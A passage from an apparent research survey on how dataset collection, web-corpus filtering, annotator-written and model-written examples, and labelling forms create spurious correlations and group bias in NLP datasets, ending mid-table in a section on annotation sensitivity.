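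A few users can also write most of the examples in a class. In the Waseem dataset, one account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, about 99%, and the next most prolific account wrote eight. Two accounts wrote 1,320 and 948 of the sexist tweets, together more than 70%. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects. If the collector splits the tweets at random, the same accounts appear in the training and test sets, so the test score will not reveal the shortcut. Two research teams gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results, but they tested this only on the Waseem dataset. Razo and Kübler point out that boosted random sampling can have the same weakness when it adds posts by users with a record of abuse.

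Testing across datasets exposed much of the problem. The classifier trained on the Waseem dataset scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five datasets. By contrast, the classifiers trained on the Kaggle comments and on Founta's tweets scored 85.8 and 84.7 on each other's data, close to their scores on their own. Some of the Waseem classifier's drop may come from a narrower definition of abuse, since Waseem and Hovy had labelled only sexism and racism, but that would not explain why it flagged harmless tweets about football.

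### Sampling method or source

The six datasets differ in both source and sampling method, so comparing them cannot fully separate their effects. Razo and Kübler therefore applied both methods to the same sources. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from the Kaggle collection and from about 1.8 million comments on the Civil Comments platform. They drew the boosted samples at random, since the Kaggle collection was already boosted and the Civil Comments collection probably was too. They drew the topic samples by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". The F1 scores below are averages of their reported scores for abusive and harmless comments.

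| Source | Sampling | Abusive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | Boosted random | 9.5% | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | Topic | 6.2% | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | Boosted random | 8.1% | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | Topic | 9.3% | 62.2 |

Topic sampling lowered the score in both sources, as Wiegand and colleagues would predict. Razo and Kübler put the difference at about one percentage point, but on this measure it is 6.6 points for Wikipedia and 2.7 for Civil Comments. The two sources differ by more, 13 to 16 points, which supports Razo and Kübler's conclusion that the source matters more than the sampling method. They found no sign that topic sampling lowers the share of abuse that is explicit. With a word list they had checked by hand, that share was about the same for both methods in Wikipedia and higher for topic sampling in Civil Comments. The longer list that Wiegand and colleagues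 used matched 77% of the harmless Wikipedia comments in a boosted sample, so the explicit shares in the earlier table are rough.

These results show how difficult a dataset is, not whether a classifier trained on it has learned a shortcut. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on comments sampled the same way as its training data, so a learned link between "feminism" and abuse would improve its score. They did not repeat the football test.

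Sampling closer to random can still leave links between a group and the abuse label. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted Founta and colleagues' tweets into topics. Most topics had no association with AAE, but some were associated with both AAE and the abuse label. Annotators who misread the dialect could have caused this as easily as the sampling could have. Sampling closer to random also collects a larger share of harmless posts, and the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) cites evidence that classifiers trained mostly on such posts may transfer less well to other datasets.

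One compromise is to search for controversy instead of particular subjects. Razo and Kübler describe a proposal to collect tweets with the most frequent hashtags of a period, or Reddit posts with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes. Both methods are meant to raise the share of abusive texts while keeping a wide range of subjects.

### Identity words in toxic comments

A dataset can link a group's name to abuse even if nobody searched for that name when collecting the texts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

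The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3 / 0.5). The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other terms. These figures are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
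|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

The labels in this collection may all be correct and still link "gay" with insults, because people used the word as an insult more often than they used it neutrally. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of such a link: the site's users, the annotators' prejudices and the way collectors choose comments to label.

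Dixon and colleagues showed that the mix of examples at least partly caused the errors. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms and were almost certainly harmless, then retrained the classifier. On test sentences built from templates, the differences in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by 29% in total. Adding the same number of random passages did not shrink them. The classifier's performance on ordinary comments hardly changed in either case, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the bias.

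### Filtering the web

Developers first train large language models to predict text, most of it from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The selection of pages determines whose writing the model learns from, and on which subjects. Because the pages have no labels, selection cannot tie a word to a label the way it does in an abuse dataset.

Some filtering is clearly necessary. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, note that much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on building an Arabic language model, reports that its filters discard a small amount of useful text but describes the net effect as "strongly positive" because they remove much more noise. But the useful text they discard may come disproportionately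 from particular groups.

**Blocklists** remove any page that contains a banned word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of one on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which was made from the April 2019 Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. The list was written to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions. Applying it reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. Longer pages have more chances to contain a banned word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained.

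Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Using a dialect classifier, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

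The dialect figures are less certain than they look. The classifier was trained on tweets, not web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to check C4 pages that it had identified as AAE. The annotators recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% therefore includes many pages that are not in AAE. Deas and colleagues did find, using a separate tool for detecting grammar, that the blocklist made every AAE feature they tracked less frequent. But the list also removed many pages that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a language model to imitate. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the remaining AAE pages reinforced stereotypes, although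 they often disagreed.

The C4 blocklist also affects which people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia pages in each of five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl. They then applied seven filters, including the C4 blocklist, a word list based on Hatebase, and three toxicity classifiers. The blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions from any group, but again more women than men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, so the gap partly reflects pornography that developers may have good reason to exclude. But the Hatebase list also matched the ordinary phrase "married to".

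### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier compares each page with text the developer already considers good. To reproduce the one used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short word sequences. Its high-quality examples came from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and its other examples were random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier therefore learned to predict where a text came from, and anything typical of the high-quality sources, including their subject matter, could stand in for quality.

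The team applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, with other features held constant, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores, but each of these differences was modest. Schools in an entirely urban county scored about 7 points higher than those in an entirely rural one, and doubling local home values added 1 point. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

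The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable news sites scored no higher than those from unreliable ones. Scores for essays from an English proficiency exam depended far more on the question than on the examiners' grade, and essays about advertising scored highest. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Filters with hand-written rules also favour some subjects. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who ran them, then tested ten filters on other pages from the same sites. The rules for the language model Gopher, which set limits on features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. They removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. Removal rates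 varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many of the pages that scored badly were product listings that probably relied on pictures, so they may have contained little useful text.

Deas and colleagues compared 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages identified as AAE than pages in the English associated with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, although the school newspaper results might lead one to expect the opposite. The experiment used only pages that the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, the range where the annotators had found the fewest real examples of AAE in C4. In a second experiment, on AAE from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics. Some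 of the apparent dialect effect is therefore due to the type of text.

Quality classifiers do not reliably remove harmful text either. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, a filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences that mentioned someone, and about 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A filter based on popular web pages also kept flagged sentences at a higher rate, 69% compared with 55% of all sentences.

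These filters have since become standard. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes them as central to many prominent datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, and to models such as Llama 3. It shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer approach where developers give a language model a written definition of quality and ask it to rate each page. The definition makes the standard explicit, but the ratings can still depend on style.

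### Language identification

Developers of English models use a language identifier to discard pages in other languages. For C4, a page needed an estimated probability of at least 0.99 of being English. LLaMA's developers used a different identifier and a threshold of 0.5. The choice of identifier may not greatly affect which subjects lose pages, since Lucy and colleagues found that four common identifiers largely agreed on which subjects scored lowest.

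These tools usually assume that a page is in one language. Lucy and colleagues found that the tools can therefore discard English text from regions where English is not the main language, if the page also contains another language. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 had only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, and 0.03% as many hosted in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The tools' effect on whole countries is hard to isolate from these figures, because many websites use servers abroad and the comparison reflects every stage of collection, including who publishes online.

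### From the corpus to the model

Most of these audits measure what a filter removes, not how the trained model changes. Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well for the groups whose pages the C4 blocklist removed, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. They did compare sentiment in C4 with the answers of a model descended from T5. In multiple-choice questions that paired ethnic groups, the model associated "Jewish" with positive answers more often than it did "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". They state that these results do not show a causal link.

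Experiments that do train models give mixed results. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Gururangan and colleagues cite work by Gao in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 quality filter lowered performance on later tasks. *FineVision* (2025), which introduced a dataset for models that process images and text, tested filters based on a language model's quality ratings and got the best results with no filtering.

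The clearest evidence about groups also comes from models trained on images and text. *FineVision* cites a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues, which found that keeping only English captions reduced a model's cultural knowledge and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. The same filter raised the model's scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, so developers who chose filters by those benchmarks would have kept it. Deas and colleagues see a similar risk for AAE, because developers often judge text filters by benchmarks drawn from academic exams and video captions, where the dialect rarely appears.

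## Asking people or models to write examples

In some datasets, annotators write the examples themselves. SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each photo caption, one for each label. MultiNLI used the same method but took its premises from ten kinds of American English, including phone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, following five versions of the instructions with examples suited to each kind of text.

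This method produces equal numbers of all three labels, so label frequency alone doesn't make any label a better guess. But workers had to find ways to make sentences true, possible or false, and many of them found the same ones.

### A habit for each label

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* gives an example of each habit.

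| Label | Habit | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Use a more general word | "A dog runs in a field" | "An animal is outside" |
| Neutral | Add a purpose or a detail | "Guy on his dirt bike doing tricks" | "The man is practicing for BMX" |
| Contradiction | Negate the premise | "A boy in a large pool" | "Nobody is in a pool" |

Gururangan and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI. For entailments, workers had replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with phrases such as "at least" and left out people's gender. For neutral hypotheses, they added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "favorite", and reasons or purposes. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "nothing", or changed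 the activity, for example to "sleeping", which contradicts almost any caption because a sleeping person can't be doing much else.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, because adding a purpose takes extra words. About half of those with five tokens or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote an entailment by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

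In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how often particular words and phrases occur with one label. In SNLI's training data, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments, 91.0% of those containing "vacation" are neutral, and 93.5% of those containing "at home" are contradictions. The links are weaker in MultiNLI, especially for entailment, where the strongest phrase they list reaches only 71.7%. One of SNLI's strongest clues is "tall human", which appears in at least 500 hypotheses, 99.7% of them neutral. Few people would choose that phrase independently, so it may come from one or a few workers.

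Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted such habits to write quickly. They also note that even the words that best predict a label are not very frequent, which means that workers used many different habits. Removing a few words from the dataset would therefore leave most of the clues in place.

### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure the clues' combined effect, Gururangan and colleagues ran a partial-input test, in which a model trains on only part of each example. They trained FastText, which uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses had contained no clues, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label.

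| Test set | Most common label | FastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

One way to read these figures is to imagine a classifier that is given the correct label for a share k of the examples and picks the most common label for the rest. If that label makes up a share m of the test set, the classifier's accuracy is k + (1 − k)m. SNLI's accuracy of 67.0% corresponds to a k of about 0.50. For MultiNLI, k is 0.29 on familiar kinds of text and 0.26 on others. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was therefore as accurate as one given about half of SNLI's labels or more than a quarter of MultiNLI's.

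Accuracy from the hypothesis alone depends on the classifier. On SNLI, Liu and colleagues reached 60.2% with a list of single words and 64.4% with a list of phrases. A small neural network, ELECTRA-Small, reached 61.6% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI*, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7%. SNLI has not changed, so the recent figures are lower because those classifiers used fewer of the clues in the hypotheses. The highest figure is therefore the best indication of how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

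*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a model that properly compared the premise and hypothesis would also get the easily guessed examples right. The test shows that a model could score well without the premise, but it doesn't show whether a model given the premise ignores it.

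### Patterns copied from the instructions

The worked example in SNLI's instructions, about two dogs in a field, shows some of the same habits. Its entailment, "There are animals outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs and contains two of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI's entailments. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose. Its contradiction contains "couch", which became another clue to the contradiction label.

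Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably gave workers these ideas. SNLI alone is not enough to confirm this, because every worker saw the example. Many of the photographs show dogs outdoors, and a worker who never saw the instructions might still have called a dog an animal.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 other datasets, most of them made up of questions and answers. They call it instruction bias, meaning that patterns in the examples shown to annotators reappear in the data the annotators write. For each dataset, they read the examples in the instructions (8.4 on average), picked out the most frequent pattern of two or more words, and searched for it in the collected data.

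On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared the pattern, as did about 60% of the items workers wrote. The table gives results for some of the datasets, based on training data except for MC-TACO, where only test data was available.

| Dataset and task | Pattern | In the instructions | In the collected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, how long events last | "How long" | 100% | 87.6% |
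| WinoGrande, common sense | "because the", "so the" and similar | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| ClariQ, asking for clarification | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers | "How many yards", "How many points" and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref, working out who or what a word refers to | "What is the name" and similar | 36.4% | 57% |
| HybridQA, general questions | "Which is", "Which was" and similar | 29.4% | 25.7% |

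In five datasets, including ClariQ and Quoref, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the instructions. Showing more examples did not reliably help. ClariQ was among the five even though its instructions had 18 examples, more than almost any other dataset's.

Some of these patterns are ordinary ways to begin an English question, and workers would have used them anyway. Parmar and colleagues reply that people can ask about duration in other ways, such as "For how much time", and that datasets for similar tasks have different patterns, with each dataset's patterns resembling its own instructions. Their better evidence comes from a small experiment in which ten NLP graduate students wrote five questions for each of two tasks, once with examples in the instructions and once without.

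| Task | Share with the pattern, examples shown | Share with the pattern, no examples | Different patterns, examples shown | Different patterns, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, "How long" | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| Quoref, "What is the name" | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

The examples made both patterns more common and the questions less varied. But students who had seen no examples still began 38% of the duration questions with "How long", so the instructions were only part of the reason it was so common. The experiment was also small, with each percentage based on 50 questions if all ten students answered every time. NLP graduate students may also write differently from paid crowdworkers.

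To test how the patterns affected models, Parmar and colleagues then trained two sizes of the language models T5 and BART on six of the datasets and compared F1 scores on test items with and without the pattern. The table, calculated from their results for each dataset, shows how many points higher the average score was on items with the pattern.

| Model | Training data | Smaller version | Larger version |
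|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Only items with the pattern | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| T5 | All items | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| BART | Only items with the pattern | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| BART | All items | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The models did worse on items that didn't follow the instructions' pattern, even when their training data included many such items. With a larger model, this gap narrowed by half or more for T5, but for BART it narrowed only slightly in one case and not at all in the other. The effect of size is therefore not consistent, although Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to instruction bias. Their averages also make T5's improvement look greater when training covered only the pattern, because the average for smaller models includes a seventh dataset, DROP, on which they did not test a larger model.

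On DROP, a model trained only on "How many" questions scored 75.7 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the other questions were not inherently harder. The model trained only on "How many" questions had probably learned to answer with numbers, and many of the other questions ask for something else. In the other datasets, some of the gap may arise because items with and without the pattern differ in difficulty.

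To reduce copying, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing, varied pool of examples. Workers might still copy, but they would not all copy the same sentences.

### Writers with a recognisable style

A worker's habits can also leave clues, which matter more when one person writes much of the dataset. Researchers often screen crowdworkers and keep a small group who write well. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the consequences by training the language model BERT on MultiNLI and on two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

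| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the five most prolific | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |

Geva and colleagues first added a code for the writer to each example. Answering a question doesn't require knowing who wrote it, but the code raised accuracy on all three datasets. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. Models don't normally receive such a code, so the researchers then tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. It identified the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.8 for the most prolific writer of OpenBookQA, who wrote 24% of the examples, and below 0.5 for MultiNLI's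 writers.

They then tested BERT on writers whose work it had not seen in training. For each dataset, they held back five groups of five less prolific writers and compared the results with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other datasets, it fell for about half of the groups and sometimes rose. The largest drops were 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI. Repeated runs on the two smaller datasets varied widely, so the individual figures are rough.

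A drop in accuracy could also mean that the writers missing from the training data wrote harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most prolific writers' examples in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whereas a few added examples should have made little difference if the questions were merely hard. BERT had learned something specific to the writer, whether wording or a preference for certain subjects and kinds of wrong answer.

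On MultiNLI, the same step changed little. Geva and colleagues think this is because the dataset is large and the work was spread more evenly among workers. But MultiNLI still has the clues that Gururangan and colleagues found. Using different writers for the training and test sets, as Geva and colleagues recommend, would not reveal these clues, because they come from habits that many workers share.

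### Stereotypes in written hypotheses

SNLI's workers had to describe a photograph they could not see, so they filled the gaps from their own expectations. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for words that were unusually common in hypotheses when the premise mentioned a particular group of people. Comparing hypotheses with premises helped to separate what the workers had added from what the caption writers had already written.

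The clearest patterns concerned gender. When the caption mentioned women, workers were unusually likely to write about gossip, husbands or actresses. When it mentioned one woman, "hairdresser" and "receptionist" were among the most associated words. The words associated with men included "supervisors", "contractors" and "engineers". Workers tended to write about cheerleading, dolls and pigtails for girls, and about fighting and sports leagues for boys.

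Rudinger and colleagues found the gender stereotypes especially strong in neutral hypotheses. A neutral hypothesis only has to be possibly true, so workers are freer to guess than when they write an entailment, which has to stay close to the caption. For the caption "Several Muslim worshipers march towards Mecca", one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as the neutral sentence. Stereotypes also appeared under other labels. For a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat, a worker wrote "A black man is in jail" as the contradiction.

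Both labels are correct by the rules of the task. The caption about Mecca neither states nor rules out that the worshippers are terrorists. Rudinger and colleagues point out that labeling a sentence neutral formally makes no claim about the stereotype, but they worry about a model that treats every neutral sentence as equally likely to be true or false, because that assumption could do more harm to groups that already face hostile stereotypes.

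The associations for race and nationality were weaker than those for gender, and they arose partly because workers often wrote a contradiction by replacing one group with another. The words most associated with "Asian" or "American" therefore include the names of other groups. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the weaker associations do not show an absence of racial stereotypes. Gender is easier to see in a photograph, and some groups appear in too few captions to produce clear statistics. Their lists also show only which words are most associated with a group, not how many hypotheses contain a stereotype. They did not train a model to see whether it would repeat the stereotypes.

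### Language models as writers

A language model can write thousands of examples quickly and costs less than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether it would also avoid the workers' habits. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers got, including the example with the dogs. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. They also tried PaLM 2, but dropped it after checking 300 examples from each model by hand, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

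They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. The last column of the table shows the results of training it on the hypotheses people wrote for SNLI and testing it on each writer's work.

| Writer | Labels judged correct | Accuracy, trained on the same writer | Accuracy, trained on SNLI's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 91% | 70% |
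| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% | 65% |

Examples written by all three models contained stronger clues to the label than those written by people. GPT-4's examples were the most accurate, but their labels were also the easiest to guess, so checking the labels would not have exposed the problem. By the calculation used earlier for SNLI, 96% accuracy is what a classifier would get if it were told 94% of the labels and guessed the rest at random. The classifier trained on people's sentences was more accurate on GPT-4's sentences than on other sentences by people, which suggests that GPT-4 repeated many of the same patterns more consistently.

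GPT-4's contradictions were particularly repetitive. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", it wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool", and it used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. That is more than one in five if a third of its roughly 134,000 training sentences were contradictions. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. A simple classifier using only the ten most informative words from each model's hypotheses labelled more than 60% of the hypotheses correctly, but with ten words from SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

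Words from the worked example became clues to the label in the models' hypotheses too. Mistral began many of its entailments with "There", as in the example's "There are animals outdoors", and 99% of its hypotheses containing that capitalised word were entailments. "Couch" and "sitting", from the example's contradiction, became clues to contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses, and "catch", from the example's neutral sentence, became a clue to the neutral label in Llama's. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied features of the prompt, as language models often do.

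The comparison with people is not entirely fair. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each new dataset, and one writer's sentences will vary less than a crowd's. Workers could also ask questions and read a warning against reusing sentences. The models handled each caption separately, so they could not detect repetition, even after writing thousands of sentences that put people in a pool. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt and did no filtering, so their results apply to unedited output and may not hold for other prompts.

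Proebsting and Poliak (2025) also looked for stereotypes in a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. The models associated women with baking, shopping and babies, and men with mowing, golf and boxing, much as SNLI's workers had. There were exceptions; for example, Llama and Mistral associated "woman" with "scientist" in entailments. Associations with race were less clear, possibly because the models mentioned race much less often than people had.

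### Newer models, rules and filters

Newer models can follow more detailed instructions, and Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used this in *SEA-NLI* to target the known habits. They had GPT-5.2 write NLI examples that depend on knowledge of Southeast Asia. For example, "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" contradicts "Dan bought a bedding item", because Golden Pillow is a kind of durian.

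Their prompt banned contradictions made by adding "not", entailments made by swapping between specific and general nouns, and neutral sentences containing words such as "might". It also required the three hypotheses for each premise to differ in length by at most four words. In a pilot, the team found that particular words in GPT-5.2's output still correlated with particular labels, so they banned those words too.

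They did not expect the rules to be enough, so they also discarded every example that was labelled correctly by either of two classifiers, one that used only word counts and a DeBERTa model trained on NLI. Only 2.07% of the examples survived the first round, and three rounds of rewriting added another 3.3%. DeBERTa reads both sentences and could have solved many of the examples by legitimate reasoning, so the 98% discarded in the first round did not necessarily all contain clues.

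A filter that keeps only examples that classifiers get wrong also favours mislabelled examples. This may partly explain why native speakers who reviewed the data changed 8.89% of the labels. The reviewers could correct such errors by reading single examples, but they could not have seen a statistical link between a word and a label that way.

Similar faults appear outside NLI. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions a language model wrote for data science courses were unsuitable. Some questions hinted at the answer, and in others only the wrong options contained a negation. A student could eliminate those options without knowing the subject, just as a classifier can identify a contradiction without using the premise.

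Researchers have also tried to make model-written text less repetitive. One method is to specify the subject, style and length of each example, but *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) notes that the results were still less diverse than real data. *BiasGRPO* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which its model-written texts scored 126.70 on a measure of how many distinct meanings a collection contains, or 73% of the score for human comments from Civil Comments. The two collections contain different kinds of text, however, so the gap may not be due to whether a model or a person wrote them. Variety in meaning also does not rule out spurious clues to the label, since sentences on many subjects can all use "not" for the same label.

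Another method is to use several models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models lost less variety when their training text came from more than one model. This should weaken the patterns specific to any one model, as hiring more people weakens those of any one writer, but it will not remove the patterns that the models share. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on one model's hypotheses and tested it on another's, it still labelled between 68% and 81% of them correctly.

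Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, compare human-written and model-written data without needing to know the clues in advance. They record the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label at each stage of training and average it for each example. Examples with a high and steady probability count as easy to learn. An easy example may contain a clue or may simply be clear, so this measure can help researchers choose which examples to check but cannot establish that an example is faulty.

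Even researchers who pay people to write examples may get text written by a language model. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers hired for one summarising task had probably used one. If those workers use the same few models, a dataset collected from thousands of people could be as repetitive as one written by a much smaller group.

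## How guidelines and labelling forms change the labels

Unlike the writers of NLI hypotheses, annotators who label existing texts add no wording of their own, but they still read each text in a form whose designer has chosen the questions about it and the possible answers. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare this to filling in a survey. A careful respondent understands the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement and then looks for the answer that fits it. An unclear term can make the respondent misunderstand the question, and a missing answer can leave them with none that fits their judgement.

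Many survey respondents also save effort. They may settle for the first acceptable answer, which researchers call satisficing, or pick the same position on the screen every time. Some give a false answer because the true one would lead to more questions. Annotators are tempted to do the same, since they often judge dozens of similar texts in a row.

A change of labelling form can shift the labels equally across groups or more for one group than another, and only the uneven shift creates a spurious correlation or group bias. Suppose annotators using one form label 30% of the tweets by each of two equally large groups as hate speech, and a new form raises the overall rate to 35%. The rate may have risen to 35% in both groups, or it may have risen to 40% in one and stayed at 30% in the other.

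| | Group A | Group B | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New form, even shift | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| New form, uneven shift | 40% | 30% | 35% |

After the even shift, a tweet's label is still independent of its group. After the uneven shift, group A's tweets are a third more likely to carry the label, and a classifier can learn that. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference. The same applies to tweets with and without a particular word. An even shift may be rare in practice, because a change in how strict annotators are mainly affects borderline texts, and one group's texts may look borderline to them more often than another's.

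### Five forms for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested annotation sensitivity, their term for the degree to which labels, and models trained on them, change with the design of the labelling task. They took 3,000 tweets from the collection that Davidson and colleagues had made with Hatebase terms, choosing some on which earlier annotators had agreed and others on which they had disagreed. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five labelling forms, all with the same definitions and examples. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet received three labels per form.

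| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
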